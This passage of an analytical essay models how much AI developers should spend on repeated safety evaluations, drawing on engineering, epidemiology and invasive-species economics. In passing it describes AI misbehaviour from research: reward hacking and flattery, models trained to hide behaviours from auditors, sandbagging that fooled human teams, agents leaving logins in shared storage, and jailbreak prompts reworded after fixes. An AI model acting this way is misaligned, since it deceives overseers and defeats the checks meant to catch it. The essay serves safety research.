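The objection is therefore correct if hazards disappear when a model is retired, but a successor can inherit them. Suppose a developer retires half its models each quarter, and each successor inherits 90 per cent of its predecessor's undetected hazards. The lapse rate is then 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 per cent, as in the running example. With no inheritance it would be 50 per cent. The replacement rate is therefore little help in setting the budget without the share of hazards that successors inherit, and I know of no measurement of that share.

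Hazards outside an AI model are less likely than those inside it to disappear when the model is replaced. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a pool of hidden software weaknesses with the same structure as the stock of hazards. Weaknesses enter through new code, updates to third-party components, configuration changes and operating mistakes. They leave when someone discovers them, or when engineers happen to remove them by retiring or simplifying a system. If nothing new arrives, discovery eventually empties the pool, but with a steady inflow the pressure persists. Replacing an AI model can add to both flows, because it removes some of the old model's weaknesses but may require new code and settings. It does not fix a login with excessive permissions that the next model also uses.

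A short life can also reduce the multiplier only slightly. If the developer will shut a system down completely after four quarters, and each later round catches 44 per cent of the remaining hazards, the multiplier is 1.9 at the start of the year, compared with 2.1 for a system that runs indefinitely. If there are no later rounds before the shutdown, the multiplier is 3.7.

### Inspecting structures and testing before approval

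Engineers have long planned inspections for deteriorating structures, where a crack missed this year may be larger next year. Bismut and Straub (2021), in *Optimal Adaptive Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Systems*, minimise the expected discounted cost of inspections, repairs and failures over a structure's service life. The carry-over rule has the same aim, but their problem is harder. At every step, the operator can leave each component alone, only inspect it, or inspect and repair it. Ten components give 59,049 combinations per step, and the best choice may depend on every earlier inspection result.

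Comparing every possible plan is impossible, so Bismut and Straub optimise simple rules, such as inspecting the whole structure whenever its estimated reliability falls below a threshold and repairing any defects. They cite earlier work in which such rules performed almost as well as the best possible plan for individual components. The carry-over rule is also a threshold rule, so the engineering results give some reason to expect that a developer would lose little by using one when the real problem is more complicated than the model.

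They also warn that planning each component separately can produce a much worse plan for the whole structure. An AI developer could make the same mistake by giving separate budgets to the teams that test the model, its tools and its permissions, when a serious failure requires flaws in all three.

Bismut and Straub also revise the plan after each inspection. In their model this cannot raise the expected cost, because the operator can always keep the old plan if it still looks best. In the running example, a settled round should reveal about nine hazards. If it reveals 20, the stock was probably larger than the developer thought, and it makes sense to update the estimate and perhaps keep searching. Engineers can base their estimates on physical models of corrosion and fatigue, although these predict deterioration only to a limited extent. AI developers have no comparable model of how hazards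 arrive and lapse.

Economists have also studied testing before a regulator approves an AI system. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models this in two periods. In the first, a limited group of people uses the system. A larger group gives a better chance of learning how harmful the system is, up to a size at which the test is certain to be informative. In the second, the regulator either approves full release or withdraws the system.

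The benefit of testing in this model comes from the second period, so a rule based only on the first would lead to too little testing. The developer also has a private reason to test, because the results help it decide whether a release is worthwhile. But Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than society about harm to others, so they have the regulator set the size of the test. They show that this kind of two-stage policy achieves the best outcome for society, while taxes on harm do not.

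In this model, the system's harmfulness is an unknown quantity, not a stock of flaws that can be repaired. Testing can reveal it but not reduce it, and the only remedy is to withdraw the system. In the hazard model, withdrawing the system without replacing it would correspond to a lapse rate of 100 per cent. A credible threat of withdrawal limits how long a dangerous flaw can do harm, provided that the test reveals the danger.

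Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, take a much wider view and consider a whole economy in which AI agents can carry out more work than people can afford to check. The unchecked work may look sound while it stores up trouble, such as a program that passes its tests but contains a hidden weakness. They write the resulting loss as

(1 − τ)(1 − s)L

where L is the amount of work that agents do, s is the share that people can verify and τ is how well the agents' aims match human intentions. With invented values, if people can verify 60 per cent of the work and alignment is 0.9, the loss equals 4 per cent of the agents' work.

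Alignment is itself a stock in this model, and it declines as the gap widens between what agents can do and what people can check, unless people work to maintain it. A firm may rationally leave work unchecked when others would bear much of the loss. Catalini and colleagues describe the consequences as a hidden debt that comes due later.

This supports counting future harm, but it does not give an evaluation budget. The loss formula gives a flow, whereas the carry-over rule requires the number of old flaws that remain and the share of them that the next search will find. Catalini and colleagues, like Bowkis and colleagues, worry about correlated errors when similar AI systems check one another, but they assume the effect is large and do not measure it.

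### Models of repeated checking in AI

Three AI papers from late 2026 come closer to the budget problem, and each contains a part of it. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, consider a chain of AI agents that pass work to one another. At each step, an agent introduces a new error with probability g. If the work it received was already faulty, a check catches the fault with probability ρ. The share of faulty work settles at

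g/(g + ρ − gρ)

The hazard model's stock settles at n/[1 − (1 − δ)(1 − q)], which becomes the expression above if n and δ both equal g and q equals ρ. This agreement confirms the accounting but is not evidence about real systems. Anand and Singh's main experiments are not such evidence either, because they simulate the paper's own equations.

A more useful result for the budget is their proof that choosing checks by looking only one step ahead is exactly optimal if the checks change neither future errors nor the signals that the person choosing them will see later. They write that the result no longer follows if a check reduces future errors. They also warn against judging a check by its one-step benefit when the current share of faulty work depends on the checking.

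In an invented example where g is 10 per cent and ρ is 50 per cent, about 18 per cent of the work is faulty. Dropping the check for one step would add about 8 percentage points of faulty work, while dropping it permanently would eventually make all the work faulty, an increase of 82 points. Someone who used the one-step figure would therefore underestimate the check's long-run value by a factor of ten.

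Majumdar and Chavan's paper is the closest to the carry-over model. Its first half tracks unblocked attacks over repeated rounds of testing and repair. If every round finds each remaining attack with probability at least ε, and repairs work and last, the chance that a given attack survives t rounds is at most (1 − ε)^t. The hazard model gives the same result when nothing lapses. With 21 hazards, a detection probability of 44 per cent and no new arrivals, the bound gives at least a 95 per cent chance that all the hazards are gone after 11 rounds, or nearly three years of quarterly searches.

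They also let the set of possible attacks grow, for instance because a model can handle longer conversations. Each attack is still eliminated eventually, but there may never be a time when none are left. The same is true in the running example, where every hazard eventually lapses or is found, yet 11.9 remain after each round.

In one of their extensions, a single repair blocks a whole family of related attacks, so protection comes much faster. Suppose there are 100 attacks in ten equal families and each round tests one attack at random. Finding and repairing every attack one by one takes 519 rounds on average, while repairing a family at a time takes 29. The budget model should therefore count each underlying flaw that one repair removes as a single hazard. A developer who counted every successful prompt as a separate hazard would overstate the number of hazards and understate how productive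 the search is.

The second half of the paper introduces money, but drops the repeated rounds. A defender commits to its spending once, and an attacker then decides how hard to search for a weakness. The two race to find it, and if the attacker wins, the break-in lasts until the defender repairs the damage. The attacker gives up if

mμ ≥ vr/k

where m is the defender's rate of discovery, μ is its speed of repair after a break-in, v is the attacker's gain for as long as the break-in lasts, r is how productive the attacker's search is and k is what that search costs. Below this level, the chance of a break-in falls with the square root of mμ. At a quarter of the deterrent level it is 50 per cent.

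In Majumdar and Chavan's game, with the speed of repair fixed, the best spending on discovery depends on its price. If discovery is expensive, the defender buys nothing beyond what it already has. At intermediate prices it buys some protection and accepts that attacks will continue, and if discovery is cheap enough it buys just enough to deter them. The carry-over model treats the harm rate as fixed, so it leaves out this response by attackers. If thorough searching deters attackers, each remaining hazard does less harm and the best budget could be higher than the model suggests. But the game covers a single opportunity for attack, with no missed hazards carrying over to the next budget, so its results cannot confirm the residual of 11.9 or the saving of 19 per cent.

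Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, use nearly the same objective as the one at the start of this section. A firm with a deployed agent minimises the discounted sum of its failure losses, evaluation costs and repair costs. To get a usable result, they approximate this problem with one in which evaluation reduces uncertainty about the agent's reliability. They say the result is a rule for monitoring, not a solution to the original problem. In their model, evaluation has no value unless the firm's repairs respond to what it finds, whereas the carry-over model assumes that engineers remove every hazard they learn about.

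A study of an AI agent that conducts job interviews shows why release dates are a poor guide to when new hazards arrive. It used human ratings of 2,611 recordings made between March and August 2026. After adjustment for differences in reviewers' strictness, the ratings showed that the agent's reliability had changed materially even between the firm's logged updates. Possible causes include unlogged configuration changes, a supplier altering a model without renaming it, and a different mix of users. A developer that evaluates only its own releases would miss such changes, though the data don't show how much a larger evaluation budget would have improved the agent.

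None of these papers solves for the budget of each round when missed hazards return, so the dollar comparison rests on the small model alone. One reason for caution is that the model assumes equal effort always finds the same share of the remaining hazards, so without new arrivals each round would find fewer than the last. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a case study of repeated audits, the third and fifth rounds found more issues than the second. The study attributes this to a widening scope, as early repairs exposed inconsistencies that other faults had hidden. The audits did not find the most consequential defect, a mismatch between the field names that two parts of the system used, until the eighth round, so a falling count after two or three rounds would have been a poor reason to cut the budget.

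The model also gives every hazard the same harm rate regardless of its age. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models weaknesses that attract more attackers the longer they stay open, and finds that a few that stay open unusually long can dominate the total. For such hazards, even the carry-over budget is too small.

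## When to remove nearly all of a hazard

In the running example, the carry-over rule leaves 11.9 of 21.3 hazards after each round. It stops there because ten new hazards arrive every quarter, each catch costs more than the last, and a missed hazard does only $40,000 of harm a quarter. If any of these facts changes, the best policy may be near-complete removal, which leaves only a small share of the stock. All values in the calculations below are invented, and they match the running example unless stated otherwise.

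### An old backlog

Suppose a developer takes over a system with 200 undetected hazards and then stops changing it, so no new hazards enter. Under the one-period rule, the developer spends $2.1 million on the first search and leaves 25 hazards. A quarter later, lapses have reduced the stock to just under 24, which is below the threshold. The developer therefore never searches again, and each remaining hazard does harm for 20 quarters on average.

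Under the carry-over rule there is also only one search, because without new arrivals the stock never climbs back to a level where searching pays. But the developer takes this into account. With no later round to catch it, a missed hazard costs the full $672,000 from the earlier table, so the search should continue until the residual is

S = [c/(aD)] · [1 − β(1 − δ)] = 25 × 0.0595 ≈ 1.5

| | One-period rule | Carry-over rule |
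|---|---|---|
| Hazards left | 25 | 1.5 |
| Share removed | 87.5% | 99.3% |
| Search cost | $2.1 million | $4.9 million |
| Lifetime harm from the hazards left | $16.8 million | $1.0 million |
| Total | $18.9 million | $5.9 million |

A model that its developer no longer trains, running with fixed tools and permissions, comes close to this case, as does old code that nobody edits. A complete freeze is probably rare, though, given that the interview agent's reliability changed even between logged updates.

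A large first search is worthwhile even if some hazards keep arriving.

| New hazards a quarter | Residual | Share of a 200-hazard backlog removed in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 99.3% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 97.6% |
| 10 | 11.9 | 94.1% |

With ten arrivals a quarter, the developer would spend $2.8 million on the first round and $0.58 million on each later round. Budgeting $2.8 million for every round would be a mistake, as would spending only $0.58 million on a system that nobody has searched before.

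### Known hazards with a fixed removal cost

Random searching becomes more expensive as hazards become scarcer. Other hazards are already on a list, and removing the last one costs no more than removing the first. If the cost is k for each, a developer can pay k today, or accept D of harm this quarter and pay k next quarter unless the hazard has lapsed. Waiting therefore costs D + β(1 − δ)k, and it is cheaper to act today if

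k < D/[1 − β(1 − δ)] = $672,000

The hazards on the list either all pass the test or all fail it, so the developer should remove all of them or none. Under the one-period rule, the limit is only $40,000.

Reliable future rounds weaken the case for searching today, as earlier calculations showed, but not the case for removing a known hazard, because postponing the work doesn't avoid the cost of removal. If removal costs $672,000, waiting a quarter saves $40,000 through interest and the chance of a lapse, but allows $40,000 of harm.

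A steady inflow of new hazards doesn't change the test either. Suppose ten hazards arrive each quarter, all of them visible, and each costs $100,000 to remove. Removing them all costs $1 million a quarter. Under the one-period rule, none would be removed, so the stock would rise to 200 hazards and cause $8 million of harm a quarter.

Excessive permissions on an access list and software packages with an existing patch meet this condition. OpenAI's shared login would have met it as soon as staff recognised the danger. The removal cost has to include disruption to work that relied on the permission, and any delay to other repairs if engineers are short of time.

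### Hazards that copy themselves

Some hazards multiply while they stay undetected. Suppose each one left after a round becomes g hazards by the next, where g is greater than one, and none arrive from outside. Removing one more today then means g fewer to find next time. But the next search will start with gS hazards, so finding each one will cost only c/(agS) at the margin. At the best residual,

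c/(aS) = D + βg · c/(agS) = D + βc/(aS)

The growth factor cancels out, which leaves

S = (1 − β)c/(aD) = 0.01 × 25 = 0.25

Faster copying creates more hazards but makes each one proportionately easier to find, so the expected number remaining is the same at any growth rate. An expected number of 0.25 means the chance that any hazard remains is at most 25 per cent.

Growth affects the cost of searching. If hazards double every quarter, each search has to halve their number, which costs $0.69 million whether it reduces 50 hazards to 25 or an average of 0.5 to 0.25. A developer who follows the one-period rule therefore spends as much on searching as one who follows the carry-over rule, and also bears $1 million of harm a quarter. Getting from 25 hazards to 0.25 takes a one-time extra $4.6 million, which the fall in harm repays within five quarters.

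Economists know this problem from invasive species, since insects that an eradication team misses this year will have offspring next year. Olson and Roy (2007), in *Controlling a biological invasion*, look for the policy that minimises the discounted sum of control costs and damage. In one of their examples, it pays to eradicate a small invasion if

k < D + βgk

where the symbols are those of the hazard model and k is the cost of removing the first small amount. If βg is above one, eradication pays even if the damage is tiny, because the bill for removal grows faster than the discount rate reduces it. With β at 0.99, growth of slightly more than 1 per cent a quarter would be enough. Olson and Roy consider only species that can grow from small numbers, but putting the hazard model's survival rate of 0.95 in place of g produces the $672,000 test for known hazards.

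More generally, they find that faster growth strengthens the case for eradication. In the hazard model, faster growth doesn't lower the residual, because the cost of finding a hazard by random search is inversely proportional to the number of hazards. Real removal costs may not follow that pattern.

Olson and Roy show that eradication may be worthwhile when an invasion is small but too expensive once it has grown, so a slow response can lose the chance to eradicate. It can even be right to eradicate small and large invasions but not medium ones. They point out that costs, damage and growth are hard to estimate early on, when prompt action would help most.

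Removing the last of an invasive species is expensive in practice too. *The Economics of Controlling a Biological Invasion*, an earlier working paper by Olson and Roy (2003), cites evidence from past campaigns that removing the last 1 to 10 per cent of an invasion may cost as much as removing all the rest. The hazard model has a similar pattern, since cutting 200 hazards to 20 costs $2.3 million and cutting 20 to two costs another $2.3 million.

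A search that is too small will not contain a self-copying hazard at all. If hazards double between rounds, each round has to find more than half of them for the stock to shrink. Epidemiologists express the same idea through the basic reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person would infect in a population where everyone else is healthy. La Torre, Malik and Marsiglio (2019), in *Optimal Control of Prevention and Treatment in a Basic Macroeconomic-Epidemiological Model*, work with a disease that leaves no immunity. It dies out if the number is one or less. Above one, the infected share of the population settles at

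1 − 1/R₀

so a reproduction number of 2 leaves half the population infected and 1.25 leaves a fifth. Public policy can reduce the number through prevention, which slows infection, or through treatment, which speeds recovery.

Good targeting can make up for a small budget. In *Who and When to Screen*, Ou, Sinha and colleagues (2019) simulated outbreaks in networks of human contacts. Health workers did not know who was infected and could screen only a fixed share of people in each round. The paper's most thorough algorithm updated each person's probability of infection whenever patients came to a clinic on their own initiative. It then chose whom to screen based on the network and the effect on later rounds.

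In a simulated network of 410 people, with infection and recovery rates estimated for influenza, this algorithm ended the outbreak by the twentieth round while screening 15 per cent of people in each round. Random screening would have needed at least 57 per cent, a figure that comes from a theoretical threshold rather than a simulation. Ou and colleagues assumed that the algorithm knew the whole network and the disease's parameters, and that screening always cured an infected person.

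The advantage of targeted screening depended heavily on the network. In another set of simulations, health workers could screen 20 per cent of people each round. The targeted method prevented about 49 per cent more infection over time than random screening in an Indian village, but only 8 per cent more in an American high school, where contacts were dense and fairly even. Targeting should therefore help an AI developer most if a few shared stores, packages or models spread hazards to many others, and if the developer has an accurate map of these links.

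Several AI hazards might multiply. Agents can leave instructions or login details in shared storage for other agents to find, as they did in OpenAI's research environment. Unwanted behaviour can pass from one model to several successors. If a developer trained three models from each existing one, and each new model inherited 90 per cent of its parent's hazards, the growth factor would be 2.7 before any retirements. These examples are plausible but unmeasured. A flaw counts as multiplying only if each copy must be removed separately.

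### Very large harm

Suppose each hazard causes $4 million of expected harm a quarter instead of $40,000, perhaps because it carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a $4 billion disaster. The one-period threshold c/(aD) falls from 25 hazards to 0.25. With the usual ten arrivals a quarter, the one-period rule leaves 0.25 hazards and the carry-over rule leaves 0.24. Both remove about 98 per cent of the stock, and their costs of $4.7 million a quarter differ by less than $1,000.

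Whether missed hazards persist matters little here because the next round will catch 98 per cent of whatever this round misses. A developer in this position can set the budget without knowing how long hazards last, but needs a reasonable estimate of the harm.

Severe harm makes the choice of rule unimportant only if thorough searches will continue. With no further search, the old backlog of 200 hazards would cost $23.5 million under the one-period rule and $10.5 million under the carry-over rule at the higher harm rate. The $13 million gap is the same as at $40,000 a hazard, because a higher harm rate reduces both residuals in the same proportion.

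Weak safeguards would meet this condition if the model can carry out a whole cyberattack or give substantial help with biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues estimated the cost of the cyberattack case. The formula treats a small chance of disaster as equivalent to its average cost. A regulator who considers that chance worse than its average cost would want to leave even less of the hazard in place.

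### Getting to zero

Random searching never brings the expected number of hazards to zero. Each $0.69 million spent only halves the number, because a random search keeps returning to places that evaluators have already checked.

An exhaustive search avoids this by working through a complete list. Suppose a developer has 1,000 service accounts, which are logins that software uses, and reviewing each one costs $1,000. For $1 million, reviewers can check them all and find every excessive permission, provided they recognise each one they see. Picking accounts at random 1,000 times, with repeats, would cost the same but cover only about 63 per cent of them.

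The two rules can lead to opposite decisions for such a list. If ten of the accounts have dangerous permissions, an average review prevents $400 of harm before the next quarter, so the one-period rule would not justify any reviews. But over the lifetime of the hazards, an average review prevents about $6,700 of harm, so the carry-over rule would justify reviewing all 1,000 accounts.

Engineers can search exhaustively through things they can list, such as permissions, software packages and network settings, including the internet access of the machines in Anthropic's misconfigured exercises. They can't do this for a hidden behaviour that only an unusual prompt would trigger, because nobody can list all the prompts that a language model might receive. Even when a list exists, the search will miss anything left off it.

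Another way to reach zero is to delete the capability that makes the hazards dangerous. If no agent has access to a payment system, a developer doesn't have to find every agent that might misuse it. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) use mathematical models to compare deletion with detection. They are economists in the US Federal Reserve System, writing in a personal capacity. In their model of an arms race between attackers and defenders, deleting a catastrophic capability works however skilled attackers become, while detection becomes less effective unless defenders keep improving it.

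For irreversible harm, Nagaraj and Lee prove that no amount of spending on detection can replace prevention. The proof assumes that reviewers cannot intercept the irreversible action. This is reasonable for an agent that publishes secret data instantly, but not for a payment that takes a day to clear, and developers can sometimes add a delay that gives reviewers time to intercept. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, so it supports the reasoning for removing a hazard but doesn't show how much harm removal would prevent.

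The running example gives a rough threshold for deletion. If every hazard depended on one permission, deleting it would be worthwhile as long as the developer valued it at less than $1.06 million a quarter, the combined cost of searching and remaining harm under the carry-over rule. If agents became better at hiding and search productivity halved, the threshold would rise to $1.54 million. But deletion closes only one route, as OpenAI found after it removed the shared login.

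### A certified end

Removing every hazard is especially valuable if the developer can be sure it has done so and stop searching. When hazards double every quarter, holding the residual at 0.25 costs $0.70 million a quarter indefinitely, including the small remaining harm. At the example's discount rate, the present value of these costs is about $70 million, which the developer would save if it had reliable proof that no hazards were left. Without that proof, it has to keep searching, because a single remaining hazard could start the growth again.

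Smallpox is a precedent from public health, since vaccination campaigns could end once the disease was gone. Barrett (2004) distinguishes three aims in *Eradication versus control*. Control means that public policy keeps an infection below the level it would reach if people protected themselves independently. Elimination goes further and prevents epidemics in one area, while eradication requires elimination everywhere.

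When eliminating a hazard would end the need to spend on controlling it, an intermediate policy can be a poor choice. *Optimal Disease Eradication* (Barrett and Hoel, 2007) derives a cost-benefit rule for eradication and applies it to polio. It finds that where eradication is feasible, the best programme uses either a low vaccination rate or enough vaccination to eradicate the disease, but never a high rate that falls short of eradication. Such a rate costs a lot every year and never lets the programme end. Under special conditions, the best choice is between eradication and no vaccination at all.

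This finding is compatible with the 98 per cent removal in the large-harm example because the circumstances differ. In that example, hazards keep arriving from outside and random search cannot remove them all, so no amount of spending ends the programme. Barrett and Hoel's result applies to an AI developer only if the hazard can be eliminated and will not return. In that case, a budget that keeps the hazard rare year after year is suspect, and it may be better to spend more for a short time or accept looser control.

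Certification is difficult because one overlooked place can undo it. Barrett writes that eradication depends on the place with the least favourable conditions and requires effective global surveillance. For an AI developer, that place might be an old saved copy of a model, like the one OpenAI's staff overlooked in the July shutdown.

If a hazard spreads between companies, no single developer can certify that it is gone. Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* models disease eradication by combining epidemiology with game theory. In the model, countries may fail to eradicate a disease through coordination alone, even when the global benefits exceed the costs. Barrett concludes that eradication will generally need strong international institutions. AI developers could face the same difficulty with a poisoned dataset or a flawed package that many of them use.

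A population sometimes dies out before anyone has removed its last members, because some species cannot sustain themselves at low numbers. Biologists call this an Allee effect. *Multilateral governance of invasive alien species management* (Boucekkine, Ruan and Sahlin, 2026) models a species that moves between two regions. The species persists in the long run whatever the two governments do, unless it has an Allee effect. In that case, they only have to push its numbers below a threshold, after which it dwindles towards extinction. If they delay until the population is too large, eradication becomes unlikely whatever they do later. Cooperation lets them succeed from a wider range of starting points.

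That model cannot be used to test whether a government should pay to remove every last individual, because Boucekkine and colleagues assume, for technical convenience, that complete eradication by control alone has an infinite cost. It is also unclear whether any AI hazard has an Allee effect. One candidate is an unauthorised practice of exchanging messages, which agents might abandon if too few others took part. A hidden weakness in code is not a candidate, because it can persist even if there are no others like it.

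### Opponents who adapt

So far we have assumed that a removed hazard stays removed, but people who benefit from a hazard may replace it with a modified version. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) studies a regulator that chooses a detection technology and a firm that may engage in harmful conduct. If the regulator catches and penalises the firm, the firm can pay to redesign the conduct, and the regulator then has to detect the new version.

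When penalties are capped, the game has three possible outcomes: the firm complies fully, does harm until the regulator recognises the conduct and then stops, or keeps redesigning. Better monitoring can move the firm from endless redesign to the second outcome, but only if the regulator's investment passes a threshold. Below that threshold, more monitoring can add enforcement work without reducing total harm.

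Suppose there are 20 hazards and opponents replace 90 per cent of those that evaluators remove. A round that finds 12 will reduce the stock by only 1.2. If a larger budget raises the number found to 18, the staff have 50 per cent more work, but the stock falls by only 1.8. In Jin and colleagues' model, the solution is to monitor so effectively that redesign is no longer worth its cost. This becomes harder if the firm also uses AI to make redesign cheaper. If human reviewers have to check every alert and are already at capacity, the rate of false alarms matters as much as the intensity of detection.

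The threshold is a theoretical result, and its level in a real case is unknown. Some field evidence supports the underlying behaviour. *Slippery Fish* (2021) reports a randomised trial in Chile where auditors inspected vendors who sold illegal fish and mystery shoppers tracked the vendors daily. Predictable and frequent audits were less effective because vendors learned to exploit loopholes. An information campaign for consumers was almost as cost-effective as the audits.

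Among AI hazards, this applies most clearly to prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, because the people who write them can reword them after each fix. It could also apply to a developer that adjusts its conduct to satisfy a regulator's tests. A moderate budget still buys a moderate improvement when the hazard is a misconfigured machine, which does not adapt to fixes. A developer or regulator facing an adaptive opponent should ask whether it can afford to pass the threshold before paying for a small increase in monitoring.

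### Can evaluation eliminate reward hacking?

An AI system is reward hacking when it gets high scores by exploiting gaps in its evaluation without doing what its developer wants. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that no evaluation with limited coverage can eliminate reward hacking. If they are right, complete removal is the wrong target for this hazard.

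Their model divides the quality of an AI agent's work into N dimensions, such as accuracy, brevity and safe use of tools. The evaluation covers K of them, with K less than N, and the agent has limited effort to divide among all N. Each dimension has a true value w to the developer, and each covered dimension also earns a reward r. A number λ between zero and one measures how far the agent follows the evaluation instead of the developer's real aims. The agent then behaves as if the weights were

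λr + (1 − λ)w for a covered dimension

(1 − λ)w for an uncovered dimension

Uncovered dimensions lose weight relative to all the others, so the agent puts too little effort into them. Covered dimensions can also get the wrong amount of effort. For example, if human raters reward pleasant answers more than the developer values them, the agent will try too hard to please people, which is one explanation of flattery in chatbots.

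Wang and Huang expect the problem to worsen as agents receive more tools, because tools can interact. If every tool adds one dimension and every pair of tools adds another, ten tools create 55 dimensions and 100 tools create 5,050. If evaluators can cover three dimensions per tool, their coverage falls from 55 per cent with ten tools to 6 per cent with 100. Keeping coverage constant would require the evaluation budget to grow roughly with the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang therefore advise developers to extend coverage where the risk is high and to train agents to share the developer's aims, instead of trying to eliminate reward hacking.

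The proof shows that some distortion remains, but not that it is large. If λ is 0.01, an uncovered dimension keeps 99 per cent of its proper weight, and the distortion might do very little harm. A developer can also still remove a particular exploit, such as an agent's ability to edit a test file. Wang and Huang accept that their result fails if evaluation covers every dimension. They consider this possible in formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) but unrealistic for general AI.

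Their model covers a single period, so it has no stock of old hazards and can't be used to work out how much of a backlog to remove. It does give a reason to expect new hazards to keep arriving, since every new tool adds dimensions that nobody has evaluated. It also strengthens the case for deletion, because under the same assumptions, cutting an agent's tools from 100 to 50 reduces the number of dimensions by about three-quarters. Evaluators would struggle to achieve as much by writing more tests.

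### Steady inflow

Olson and Roy's case for eradication assumes that an eradicated species does not come back, and they accept that a risk of reinvasion would change the value of eradication. AI developers constantly face a similar risk, because they keep adding models, tools and code. They therefore have to repeat the removal indefinitely, and each time pay again to find the last few hazards, which are expensive to catch.

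In the running example, with ten arrivals a quarter, removing nearly all the hazards would cost more than it saves. If a developer held the residual at 1.5, the right level for the old backlog, searching and harm would together cost $2.1 million a quarter, about twice as much as under the carry-over rule. Holding it at 0.25, the right level for self-copying hazards, would cost $3.1 million more in searching each quarter than the carry-over rule and prevent less than $0.5 million of harm.

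It may be better to reduce the inflow of new hazards. *On Prevention and Control of an Uncertain Biological Invasion* (Olson and Roy, 2005) examines when a government should rely on prevention, control, or both if invasions arrive at random. For the AI developer in the running example, halving the number of new hazards would save about $290,000 a quarter, so any measure that did this for less, such as giving new agents fewer permissions by default, would be worth its cost.

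## Estimating what an evaluation misses

In the running example, the developer knows that ten hazards arrive each quarter and that one unit of effort finds 63 per cent of them. A real developer knows neither figure and sees only the hazards its evaluators find. Ten finds could come from a thorough search of a fairly safe system or a poor search of a dangerous one. The developer can get the price of effort from its accounts, but it has to estimate the detection probability, inflow, lapse rate and harm rate from indirect evidence.

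### Planting known flaws

The most direct way to measure the detection probability is to hide some known flaws, run a normal evaluation round and count how many the evaluators find. Suppose staff plant 20 flaws and the evaluators, who don't know how many there are, find 14. The estimated detection probability is then about 70 per cent, but with so few planted flaws the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 46 to 88 per cent. If the round used one unit of effort, this interval puts search productivity (a) between 0.6 and 2.1. With the other invented values of the running example, the carry-over budget is then between $0.40 million and $0.73 million a quarter. Staff also have to remove every planted flaw afterwards, because any left in place would add to the stock.

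Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with 56 AI models in *AuditBench*. They trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

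The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool. Averaged across tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3 per cent for the easiest group of models to 22.2 per cent for the hardest, depending on how the researchers had trained them. On the hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve additional tools than with conversation alone.

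Discovery rates vary widely around these averages, depending on the behaviour. Using conversation alone, the agent identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. If every behaviour had the same 35.5 per cent chance of discovery in each run, two runs would find 58 per cent of them. If the agent always found the same 35.5 per cent, a second run would add nothing. The hazard model assumes the first case, and the AuditBench results lie between the two.

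A different tool can help with behaviours that the usual tool misses. When the agent could read summaries from a separate auditing program, it identified deference to users in 41 of 64 runs. But it relied on the summaries so much that its success with animal welfare fell from 60 runs to 37.

Planted flaws are not a random sample of real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours deliberately trained into a model may be easier to find than those that emerge on their own. Their agent was also told that every model had a hidden behaviour. On the other hand, a more capable investigator or a human team might do better. The AuditBench paper recounts a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective.

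*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they concealed an ability during a test, and another team had to identify them. After 160 person-hours, the second team had classified one model correctly. It had missed a sandbagging model and wrongly labelled all three harmless ones as sandbagging. Another 80 hours, with greater access to the models, raised the score to two out of five, which is still worse than guessing.

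Taylor and colleagues point out that the exercise was too small to yield a detection probability. It does show that false alarms can outnumber misses, and the hazard model has no term for false alarms. If each round produces 20 false alarms and engineers spend $5,000 investigating each one (both figures invented), the round costs another $100,000.

Developers can test their monitoring in the same way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes Chan and colleagues' proposal that a developer direct an AI system to try to subvert the developer's research, then check whether the usual oversight would catch the attempt.

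### Comparing two independent teams

Evaluators can plant only flaws that somebody has thought of. Capture–recapture uses real hazards instead. Ecologists use this method to count fish. They mark a catch, release it, and see what share of a second catch is marked. For an AI system, two teams search for hazards independently, and engineers fix nothing until both finish.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that team A finds 12 hazards, team B finds 10, and six are on both lists. Team A found six of team B's ten hazards, so its detection probability is about 60 per cent. If 12 hazards are 60 per cent of the stock, the stock is

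12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The teams found 16 different hazards between them, so about four remain.

The estimate of how many hazards remain can change by a factor of almost two if the lists share one more or one fewer hazard. With seven shared hazards instead of six, the estimate would be about two, and with five, about seven.

A worse problem is that some hazards are easier to find than others. Suppose there are ten easy hazards, which each team has a 90 per cent chance of finding, and ten hard ones, which each team has a 10 per cent chance of finding. On average, each team will find ten hazards, about eight of which the other team will also find. The formula then gives a total of about 12 hazards, almost all of which the teams have found. The actual total is 20, and about eight remain unfound.

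Two teams that use the same AI model as their investigator will tend to overlook the same hazards, so an estimate based on the overlap between their findings is likely to be too low. It is safest to treat the estimate as a lower limit on the number of hazards, unless the teams have split the system between them, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high.

### What a clean result means

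Evaluators often find nothing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its system has a particular hazard, and a round would find it half the time if it were there. Writing p for the initial probability, the probability after a clean round is

p(1 − q)/(1 − pq) = (0.2 × 0.5)/(1 − 0.1) ≈ 11 per cent

This is a small improvement, because half of the systems with the hazard would also pass. If q were 90 per cent, a clean round would reduce the probability to 2.4 per cent. A developer without an estimate of q can't say how reassuring a clean result is.

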